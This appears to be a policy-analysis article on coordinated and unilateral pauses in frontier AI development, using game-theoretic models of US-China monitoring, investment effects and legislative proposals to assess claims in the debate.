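| 5% | 44% | 1 in 7 | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 1 in 80 | 57% | 6% |

A laboratory that alone cuts its research to 5 percent of compute loses more than half its chance of winning, and the risk falls by only 10 percentage points. If all laboratories must observe the same limit, it keeps its one-in-three chance and the risk falls by 35 points. These cuts are far more drastic than a six-week delay because they last for the whole period.

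Rivals slow down a little in these examples, partly because they have less to fear from a competitor that has fallen far behind. Real rivals might not slow down. In the baseline, rivals don't change speed when a company slows down slightly. If the prize were smaller compared with what the companies are worth without it, rivals would speed up in response.

A voluntary promise by all three laboratories to keep to 0.06 percent wouldn't solve the problem, because each could improve its chances by speeding up, even if it expected the others to keep their word. Thezvi concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company won't pace itself on its own beyond admitting outside evaluators. Anthropic's six-week delay a month later shows that it will accept a short delay, but the model's common rule would require much more.

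## How the result changes if rivals pause together

If the United States and China stop frontier development together, China can't catch up while American laboratories wait, so the usual objection to a pause no longer applies. Each government instead worries that the other is secretly continuing and that it will find out too late to respond.

The terms of the agreement also affect the American lead. If both countries freeze their models where they are, the lead stays the same. If they agree on a common ceiling, Chinese laboratories can keep working until they reach it, as the 2023 letter would have allowed. China therefore has more reason to want a ceiling, while the United States has more reason to want a freeze.

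In Gan's scenario, which assumes a freeze, a 12-month pause by both countries lowers the worldwide risk of catastrophe from 80 percent to 27 percent, hardly better than the 29 percent when the leader pauses alone. Pausing together helps mainly because the pause can last longer than 12 months, the point at which the follower would overtake a leader that paused alone. A 24-month joint pause lowers the risk to 7 percent, and a 36-month one to 2.3 percent. These figures assume that nobody cheats and, as before, that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's AI. Without that second assumption, a 24-month joint pause leaves a risk of 79 percent.

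### Answering a breach in time

A country can detect a breach and still lose by it, if it has no time left to respond. Gan builds this into a game between a leader and a follower. At a review date, each country either keeps to the pause or secretly resumes development. The payoffs, in arbitrary units, are the same for both countries:

- if both keep to the pause, each gets 2.5;
- if both race, each gets 1.0;
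- if only one resumes and the other doesn't respond in time, the one that resumes gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6.

Without monitoring, each country does better by resuming, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1.0, although both would prefer 2.5.

Monitoring can change this. Let *m* be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a secret programme, and *w* the response window, meaning the number of months in which a discovery still comes early enough. After a timely discovery, the other country restarts and both end up racing. A country tempted to cheat has to weigh 3.2 if it succeeds against 1.0 if the other side catches it. It keeps to the pause if

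*m* ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)) ÷ *w* = 0.383 ÷ *w*.

Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*. Neither will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so *m* can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556. The other condition requires *m* to be at least 0.383 ÷ *w*, so both can hold only if *w* is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months.

If the follower breaks the pause, Gan takes the window to be the time the follower needs to catch up, because the leader loses its lead at that point. The window is 12 months at the start of the pause. It shrinks as the pause continues, even though the gap between the two countries' models stays the same, because compute keeps growing and a secret programme that starts later runs faster.

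| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Until month 18.9, each country gets more from cooperating than from racing, which has a payoff of 1.0. At month 24, monitoring could still deter a breach, but cooperating would leave each country with less than 1.0.

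Deterrence is a weak standard here because, at the start of the pause, the most monitoring either country would pay for gives only about a 49 percent chance of catching a breach in time. A government that wanted a 90 percent chance would have to spend 5.2 units, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. A cautious government could therefore refuse to sign an agreement that satisfies Gan's conditions.

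### What moves the deadline

The 18.9-month figure depends on inputs that Gan chose. The payoffs come from the values he puts on survival and strategic control, and he says there is no evidence to guide those values. He also assumes the monitoring cost and the 12-month window for answering a breach by the leader. In the main example, a country can restart as soon as it discovers a breach.

| Change to Gan's example | Cooperation holds until |
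|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and verify it | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| Restarting takes one month | Month 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | Month 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It can't start |

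Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer and so more valuable. Both countries will then spend more on monitoring and have less to gain by cheating. With monitoring at half the cost, the limit of 31.8 months comes from the planned length of Gan's pause, which is 36 months. After month 31.8, a secret programme would have too little time to catch up before the scheduled restart.

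A follower six months behind the leader but with equal compute would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months. If the countries also had equally good models, a country that cheated would be ahead at once, so Gan instead considers how long it would need to build a decisive lead. Cooperation holds until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes as much progress as a laboratory makes in its first 12 months at full speed, but it can't start if six months' progress is enough. American chip controls therefore make a joint pause easier to police, although they are one of China's main grievances.

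Cooperation also depends on a believable threat to restart development if a rival breaks the pause. In the main example, governments think a race carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe, half the 80 percent in Gan's own scenario. At 80 percent, a leader that discovers a breach would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race, so rivals would not believe its threat. Safety research makes the threat believable after 6.1 months, and cooperation then holds only until month 10.4.

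The model also treats being overtaken as decisive, although in Gan's scenario a leader that pauses for 36 months can still finish first. If only finishing first matters, the follower gains little by breaching the pause, and the deadline in the main example matters much less.

### Whether self-interest would be enough

Greater danger can also make a country less willing to cheat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of losing control of the system. "Pausing" here means developing more slowly but with complete safety, so a state that pauses can still win later.

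A safe win is worth 1. A state keeps to a mutual pause if the cost of losing control, *C*, satisfies

*C* ≥ (*W* ÷ 0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15 ÷ *σ*)) × *P* − 1

where:

- *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 if the loser does just as well to 1 if the winner takes everything;
- *σ* is technological uncertainty;
- *P* is the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice.

The table gives the thresholds for two equally capable states, calculated from the paper's formulas.

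| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | A mutual pause is stable if *C* is at least | Each state pauses whatever the other does if *C* is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, both states prefer a mutual pause to a race, but each will race if it expects the other to. Roussel and colleagues call this the "world of trust". Below the lower threshold, racing is the only stable outcome. When one state is far ahead, another possible outcome is that it pauses while the laggard races.

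In this model, a mutual pause is easiest between equals and harder when one state leads. If the frontrunner has a 73 percent chance of winning, the threshold in the first row rises from 1.6 to 2.8, because the laggard expects to lose anyway and has more to gain by racing. Gan finds that a pause is hardest between equals, because they have the least time to respond to a breach. The results differ because Roussel and colleagues leave out secret breaches and the time needed to respond.

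The paper interprets *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In its formulas, however, one of the two states always wins, so a higher *σ* means that the result depends more on luck. The model supports the claim that states are more willing to pause when they can't tell who would win, but it offers little evidence about states that doubt anyone can build superintelligence.

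The two models differ most on whether a country gains by cheating. In Gan's example, a country that advances alone faces a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. If that risk were above 34 percent, cheating would be worth less than cooperating, and neither side would need monitoring to deter the other. How much verification a joint pause needs therefore depends partly on how dangerous each government thinks its own secret programme would be.

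Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the new AI safety institutes, but they acknowledge that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited. Most of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and it doesn't show how leaders weigh the danger against the possible gains. The paper is a preprint, and two of its co-authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

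### Plan A and its five-year pause

The most detailed proposal for a joint pause is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends but does not predict. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. They pause development in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. Without the agreement, the scenario has superintelligence arriving in 2030. According to Gan's account, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, companies train models only in audited clusters, and research is open.

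A five-year pause is much longer than any in Gan's main results. By 2035, six years of open research might have made the two countries nearly equal, so his formula for equally matched countries probably fits better. If compute doubled every six months, it would grow about 1,000-fold during the pause. A secret programme could then build a decisive 12-month lead in about 16 days instead of 12 months. Monitoring would have to cost about a thirteenth of what Gan assumes, and a country would have to discover the breach and restart within those 16 days. This is only a rough test, because Gan's pause begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering, an earlier stage than Plan A's.

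Counting chips would help a great deal, because in Gan's model a country that cheats does so with its whole research programme. Suppose inspections were good enough that a country could hide only 1 percent of its research compute. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the secret programme would run at a tenth of full speed. By the same formula and at Gan's monitoring cost, cooperation between equals would then last until about month 52 instead of month 12. That is close to the five years that Plan A needs.

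Finding all but 1 percent of a country's chips would be difficult. If China has less than a tenth of the world's AI computing power, 1 percent of its stock in January was at most about 15,000 H100 equivalents, a small fraction of what Huawei alone obtained in violation of export controls. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global chip registry, identity checks on buyers and location checks on chips after sale. They also propose chips that enforce built-in limits on training, but acknowledge that some of this hardware is not ready.

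Inspections can also expose military and commercial secrets. According to research Gan cites, arms control is rare for this reason, but he leaves the risk out of his model. If governments take it into account, his dates are too optimistic.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an even longer halt, potentially lasting decades, which countries would introduce in stages. Over such a period, any growth in compute would make it much harder to respond in time.

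### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments are still far from such an agreement. In September, they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents to each other, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Earlier that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

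The think tank still wanted the two sides to discuss pacing. It argued that they need shared self-interest rather than trust, and that China's Communist Party has reason to fear an uncontrollable model from an American laboratory. It also described a Chinese state broadcaster's conditions that the talks should separate real security threats from technological competition and that American rules should apply equally to American companies.

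In November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition between the two countries and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

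None of these measures limits training or lets one country inspect the other's chips. The incident channel could speed up a response once a breach is known. In Gan's example, cutting the response time from one month to zero extends cooperation from month 14.8 to month 18.9. But the channel relies on governments to report their own incidents, so it would not reveal a secret programme.

Bessent and Trump have also given different reasons for racing. Bessent's objection leaves open that the United States might pause if China did, which is the trust problem Roussel and colleagues describe. Trump said after the summit that "Whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's term for AI, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). If he believes that, he sees the winner's advantage as close to its maximum, and he would have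 to see much greater danger before he thought a pause worthwhile.

### What would happen to investment

Gan counts lower spending as a benefit of a joint pause. Each country gains 1.5 units by cooperating, 0.6 from spending less on development and 0.9 from lower risk. The reduced spending would be lost revenue for chipmakers and builders.

An AI company would probably lose less by pausing with its rivals than by pausing alone, because no rival could win its customers with a newer model. It would still need another use for its research chips. Anthropic would have to more than triple its capacity for serving customers to use all of its research chips.

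Construction of chip factories and data centres could continue during a joint pause, depending on what the agreement covers. Gan assumes that it does, and both governments would have reason to allow it, since the country with more chips could advance faster after the restart. But every new chip that can train frontier models shortens the response window and adds to the compute overhang, so an agreement that allows construction is the hardest to keep, although it costs investors the least.

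Slower growth in compute would make an agreement last longer but reduce investment in data centres. For two equal countries, Gan's formula gives an agreement that holds for 12.4 months if compute doubles every six months, and about 28 months if it doubles every year. If compute stopped growing, the window in which the agreement holds would stop shrinking, but companies would buy little more than replacement chips, and most of the expected spending on new data centres would disappear.

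The "hardwired pause" would avoid part of this choice, because factories could keep making chips without adding training capacity. This works only if nobody can convert those chips to training.

The effect also depends on how capable AI is when development stops. A pause at today's level would leave investors with models that many businesses still find unreliable. Plan A would stop at the level of top human experts, when companies would have far more to sell. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a scenario, not a forecast, in which economic growth roughly doubles every year under the plan. Growth anywhere near that scale would require a great deal of new construction.

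Companies could also try to move training to countries outside the agreement. Investment would then leave the United States and China while development continued, so the agreement would have to cover American and Chinese companies abroad or include the host countries. Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to be harder to sustain with more players. Trump said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres overseas. If he enforced that, more spending would stay in the United States, and inspectors would have fewer places to look for American chips.

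## How the claims made in policy debate hold up

A joint pause needs China's agreement, so most of the American debate is about what the United States should do alone. Everyone in that debate makes a claim about what a slowdown would change, but few say how long it would last, where the work would go, what China would do and how large the effect would be.

### The claim that slowing down hands China the lead

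In September, a reporter asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down. He answered that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to Superville and Tang's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). In June, his former AI adviser, David Sacks, had said that the lead was six to nine months and that the United States could lose it through overregulation, as Moriarty reported in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026).

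For the United States to lose its AI lead over China, regulation would have to delay American laboratories by at least six months, even if Chinese ones kept up their present speed. The warning that regulation would end that lead therefore applies more to a long pause than to testing rules or short waiting periods.

Sacks also told AI executives that they could slow down without anyone's permission. This advice is hard to reconcile with a fear of China, because a voluntary delay shortens the lead as much as one the law requires. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Sacks also suspects regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules that hold back newer rivals. That suspicion explains his advice better, and he could be right about it even if a slowdown did not shorten the lead. The administration has also accepted a short interruption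 itself. In June, Garekar notes, it used export-control law to block two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks over fears about their cybersecurity safeguards.

Opponents of data-centre bans also claim that the bans would help China. Senator Fetterman responded to New York's permit pause with "China wins". *New York Data Center Moratorium is Bad for the State and America*, from the free-market think tank R Street, agrees with him and predicts that some firms and jobs will leave New York. But any that move to another state, such as Pennsylvania, would stay in the United States. R Street doesn't estimate how much capacity the country would lose or how many months its lead would shrink as a result.

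Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another think tank, makes the argument more carefully. In *Time for an 18-Month Moratorium on Data Center Moratoriums* (2026), he concedes that one county's ban won't decide the national outcome but argues that hundreds of them could. So far, local bans have held up only 2.3 GW, compared with 38 GW expected to open in 2027. If each doubling of compute adds 3.25 months to the American lead, bans that left American computing capacity 10 percent lower than it would have been would shorten that lead by about two weeks. A 10 percent reduction is more than those figures suggest. Bans that halved American capacity would shorten the lead by more than three months.

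### The claim that the race is overstated

Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez want an open-ended national freeze on data centres. Their bill addresses the worry about China mainly through an export ban. Sanders has also called for international cooperation, at a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists. He and Ocasio-Cortez are therefore assuming that China would either cooperate or run short of chips. They haven't estimated the lead that would remain.

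Other critics doubt that China is in the same race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on using AI throughout the economy and doesn't mention artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The government also hasn't gathered the country's compute into one project, as a serious state effort to build such systems would require. If this reading is right, Beijing would be less likely to answer an American pause with a crash programme.

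The American lead over China could shrink during a pause, whatever the Chinese government plans. Transformer acknowledges that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build artificial general intelligence. Their companies would presumably keep improving their models while American development stopped.

Companies have found the race with China useful for resisting regulation. Mark Zuckerberg warned senators about Chinese competitors in 2018, when Facebook (now Meta) faced regulation over a privacy scandal. Opponents of a 2024 California bill on safety testing said it would let China take the lead. A company's interest in a claim is a good reason to check it, but measurements put Chinese models only months behind, whatever the companies' motives. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* therefore goes too far in concluding that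 the threat is "nothing more than a performative manipulation".

A better criticism is that people who warn about losing the lead seldom say what they would lose. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks which capabilities the lead covers, how large it has to be, and how a slightly better model would lead to military dominance when factories, energy and alliances also matter. In the replay of the 2023 pause, a three-month delay would have given China the best model for about eight weeks, and it isn't obvious what harm that would have done.

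People who agree that America must win can want opposite policies. For Sacks, winning means the world runs on American technology, and he would rather have Chinese AI running on American chips than on Chinese ones. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants to keep those chips out of China because they would help it build better models. Selling them might extend America's lead in market share while reducing its lead in model quality.

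### Preparing to slow down without stopping construction

More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies have now signed the July statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. They argue that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that having the option to pace it is a good response.

The Institute for Progress found some evidence for the first part, including a simple forecast by METR that AI will do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. It was less clear in August whether automation was already speeding up progress. Anthropic's own tests showed its models on a faster trend, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration. The institute found that the second and third parts depend more on qualitative argument, and that the letter contains no specific justification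 for any of the parts.

It still recommends preparing, because the risks could be serious. It would have policymakers choose measures that:

- target only research that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring other benefits, if the risks turn out to be small;
- don't put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
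- don't create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

A broad ban on data centres fails the second test, since it withholds compute from every user.

The Institute for Progress also compares a planned slowdown with what might follow a serious accident, rather than with unrestricted development, as most people do. The think tank worries that, without preparation, an accident would lead frightened politicians to adopt something cruder, such as a construction ban. If that is likely, a planned slowdown could leave the country with more investment than doing nothing now. This argument depends on a political forecast that is hard to test.

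The proposal leaves the length of any slowdown open because nobody has set the thresholds that would trigger it. The think tank thinks AI might advance much faster than it does today even if research were paced. It also proposes extending the American lead through tighter chip controls, action against distillation and better protection of models, but it doesn't calculate how much of the added lead a slowdown would use up.

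### Slowing down by law

Amodei's proposals have grown stricter as models have improved. He explained in June that Anthropic at first supported laws that only required transparency because it feared that rules written too early would miss the real risks. That month he also proposed mandatory testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

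By September, Amodei wanted to slow AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks they can learn more from today's models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes outside evaluators inside each company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with governments such as China's.

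Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable" but outlines a law with five elements:

1. companies assess the risks of each frontier model before training it or using it internally;
2. government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and the government can block dangerous ones;
3. independent evaluators get roughly the same access as employees;
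4. a new frontier model can't help to improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days;
5. companies can't train or release models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved enough.

States could pass laws stricter than the federal one, and a company that obeyed the federal law would still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Hours after the essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people, The Business Times reported.

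The waiting period is the element whose effect is easiest to express as a delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that effect if the waiting period began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement. Full automation of AI research would arrive about two months later, and AI able to do nearly all office work about 3.5 to 5 months later. The 14-day wait Anthropic is trying out would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if it continued throughout that period. The company's six-week postponement of a training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because its other research continues. Lifland thinks that last figure is slightly too low and considers all the estimates very uncertain.

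On these estimates, the waiting period would provide less than half of the extra year that Amodei wants. The fifth element would have to provide most of the rest, and the delay it would cause is as hard to predict as the delay from a risk ceiling.

Amodei says coordinated pacing wouldn't sacrifice the American lead. But he also says US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI. A five-month delay fits within that lead, but a two-year delay doesn't unless China slows down too. He wants to hold China back by restricting its access to chips and foreign data centres, and by preventing theft and distillation. In Gan's constant-speed model, a leader seven months ahead stays ahead for 14 months after a complete halt if 80 percent of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. The leader could then delay for a year and stay ahead. It could do so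 for two years only if it slowed down instead of stopping, or if controls on China worked very well.

Some of Amodei's critics think his law would do too little. Lifland expects making the risk very small to take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing. Representative Ro Khanna wants to pause self-improving AI, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Representative Greg Casar and Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A permanent American ban would leave China free to build it later, so the outcome would depend almost entirely on how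 China responded.

China may not welcome even a moderate plan that includes export controls. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state-run Global Times called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

| Who | How long | Where the work goes | What China does | Claimed outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump and Sacks | Not stated | Not stated | Keeps going | US loses its lead |
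| R Street | One year | Out of New York | Competes harder; details not stated | Lost investment and a weaker US position; no estimate of lead |
| Atkinson | 18 months | To other places | Keeps building | Serious harm if hundreds of counties follow |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez | Until Congress passes safeguards | Export ban keeps chips from most countries | Cooperates or lacks chips | Less harm; lead not estimated |
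| July signatories | Not stated | Not stated | Joins an international effort | An option to slow down later |
| Institute for Progress | While research exceeds a risk threshold | To customers and safety research | Stays behind because of controls | Lower risk; lead not estimated |
| Amodei | 60 to 90 days per model; a year or two in all | To safety work | Stays behind because of controls | Much lower risk and no loss of lead |

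### Disagreements about facts and about values

Much of the dispute is about facts. Trump calls the industry's warnings a hoax and says robots won't take over the world. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Trump and Amodei could disagree about slowing down even if they agreed completely about the value of leading China. Amodei and Lifland both take the danger seriously but disagree about how many years of work it would take to make advanced AI safe.

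Values matter when people accept the same forecast but choose differently. Let *v* be the harm of losing the lead as a fraction of the harm of an AI catastrophe. Leaving other costs aside, a slowdown is worthwhile if

reduction in the chance of catastrophe > *v* × increase in the chance of losing the lead.

Suppose a slowdown raises the chance of losing the lead by 30 percentage points. Someone who thinks losing it would be a tenth as bad as a catastrophe should accept the slowdown if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than 3 points, while someone who thinks it would be half as bad should require more than 15. If the whole risk is 10 percent, as some AI researchers think, no slowdown could lower it enough for the second person. In Gan's much more dangerous scenario, a 12-month pause by the leader lowers the risk by 51 points, and both people should support it.

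The formula leaves out the harm caused by delay. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, counts slower medical progress as a serious loss. Sanders gives more weight to the harm that building data centres does to workers and communities. That harm could justify a construction ban even if AI carried no risk of catastrophe.

thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country, because the answer would show how much of his opposition to a pause is about China. If he would support one, the disagreement is about whether such a pause is possible. Otherwise, he must think the benefits of continuing outweigh the danger even without a rival.

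### Rare earths, nuclear power and gas

Opponents of construction bans often cite industries that America neglected. Quaglione's example is rare earths, metals used in electronics and magnets. The Mountain Pass mine in California was once a major source, but its owners had cut operations drastically by 2000. American industry came to rely on Chinese producers for more than 90 percent of its rare earths.

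The mine's decline shows that an industry can be hard to rebuild after its suppliers and skilled workers have gone, but it is weaker evidence about a temporary ban. Quaglione attributes the decline to cheaper Chinese competition as well as environmental concerns and regulation, so some of it would have happened anyway. China could also supply the metals that America stopped producing, but today it lacks enough advanced chips for its own laboratories, let alone for America's customers. The analogy would fit better if a freeze lasted long enough for chipmakers and builders to move abroad permanently.

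He also argues that American presidents after Jimmy Carter relied on oil reserves and lower prices instead of building a secure energy supply. No ban caused that failure, and shale gas later made the country much less dependent on imports. The example supports investing early, but it offers little evidence of what a moratorium would do.

R Street compares data centres to nuclear power, which it says overregulation held back for half a century. Regulation did raise costs and cause delays, but utilities also cancelled reactors because electricity demand grew more slowly than they expected and borrowing became expensive. The United States still generates more nuclear electricity than any other country, because reactors run for decades. AI chips become outdated within a few years, so a country that stopped installing them for long would lose its advantage much faster than the nuclear comparison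 suggests.

The think tank's other example, New York's ban on fracking for gas, works against its claim about China. New York gave up drilling jobs and tax revenue, but companies drilled in Pennsylvania and other states, and American gas production reached record levels. A state ban on data centres could have the same result if other states have enough power.

### What happened when America restricted stem-cell funding

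A better-measured precedent comes from biology. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem-cell research to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money. *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), by the economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern, estimated the policy's effect on American research.

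They used citations to track the research. A paper that cites one of the field's founding discoveries probably builds on it, so counting such papers by American authors measures how much follow-on work the country was doing. Because the field was growing quickly, they used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group and treats the gap as the policy's effect.

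American scientists published an estimated 35 to 40 percent fewer follow-on papers than they would have without the restriction. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and it shrank afterwards. Researchers at elite American institutions and Americans who worked with foreign partners led the recovery.

The restriction lasted until 2009, so scientists recovered while it was still in force. The study is therefore evidence that researchers find ways around a partial restriction. It doesn't show how fast a field rebounds after a complete halt.

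A pause on frontier AI could cause a larger loss than the stem-cell policy did. Private companies pay for most frontier development, and a legal pause would bind them, whereas the stem-cell policy did not restrict private funding. Biologists also publish most of their findings, which made it easier for Americans to keep up with work abroad. But America's position in AI might erode more slowly, because Chinese AI laboratories have more trouble getting advanced chips than foreign biologists had getting the materials they needed.

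The outcomes also differ, because Furman, Murray and Stern counted research papers, while a lead in AI depends on having the best model. Their 35 to 40 percent figure therefore can't be converted into months of lead. The largest AI companies may recover first, as elite institutions did, because they too have more money and better connections than others. They could use foreign data centres or buy capacity from smaller firms.

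### How legislatures have judged the proposals

No American legislature appears to have published an estimate of how its moratorium would affect national investment or America's lead over China. Even local analyses can overlook what would happen without a ban. When Montgomery County in Maryland approved an 18-month ban in July, its budget office concluded that the ban would "not affect County revenues or expenditures" because it required no county spending. Atkinson objects that the county would forgo tax revenue.

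The ban halted a $1.4 billion project whose developer expected to pay the county about $758 million in tax over 15 years, or about $51 million a year on average. If the project opens 18 months late, the county's tax revenue will run about $76 million behind schedule. If the developer leaves, the county could lose the full $758 million. A useful official estimate would have included the likelihood of each outcome and a check of the developer's figures.

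Officials gave mostly local reasons, and none of the arguments below depends on what China does. The Montgomery County bill's lead sponsor cited the Potomac River, electricity bills and the need for time to make good decisions. Another council member doubted that the promised profits would come. The county's chamber of commerce and an electricians' union opposed the ban because of lost tax revenue and jobs. In Maine, Governor Mills also based her veto on a single local project.

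Polls show public opposition to data centres more clearly than support for any particular policy. In a spring Gallup survey, included in a collection of polls by Common Dreams, 71 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centres locally. In an autumn Reuters/Ipsos poll, three in four said AI companies weren't doing enough to prevent serious harm. Neither result shows how many people want a national freeze, because someone can oppose a data centre nearby and accept one in another state, or how much of the lead over China people would give up for more safety.

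In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, supported guardrails that would preserve the country's edge over China, while Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, wanted to slow AI development. Neither gave concrete steps, Superville and Tang reported. The Democrats' large gains in November make safety legislation more likely, according to The Business Times. A safety bill would still face the same obstacles in the Senate and the White House as a construction freeze.

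Lawmakers are negotiating to add three export-control bills to a defence bill that must pass before the end of the year. Amodei supports all three, the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). OpenAI supports them too. The bills would include closer tracking of exported chips, tighter limits on sales of chipmaking equipment and an 18-month ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China. If that ban began in January, it would run until the middle of 2028 and cover most of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.
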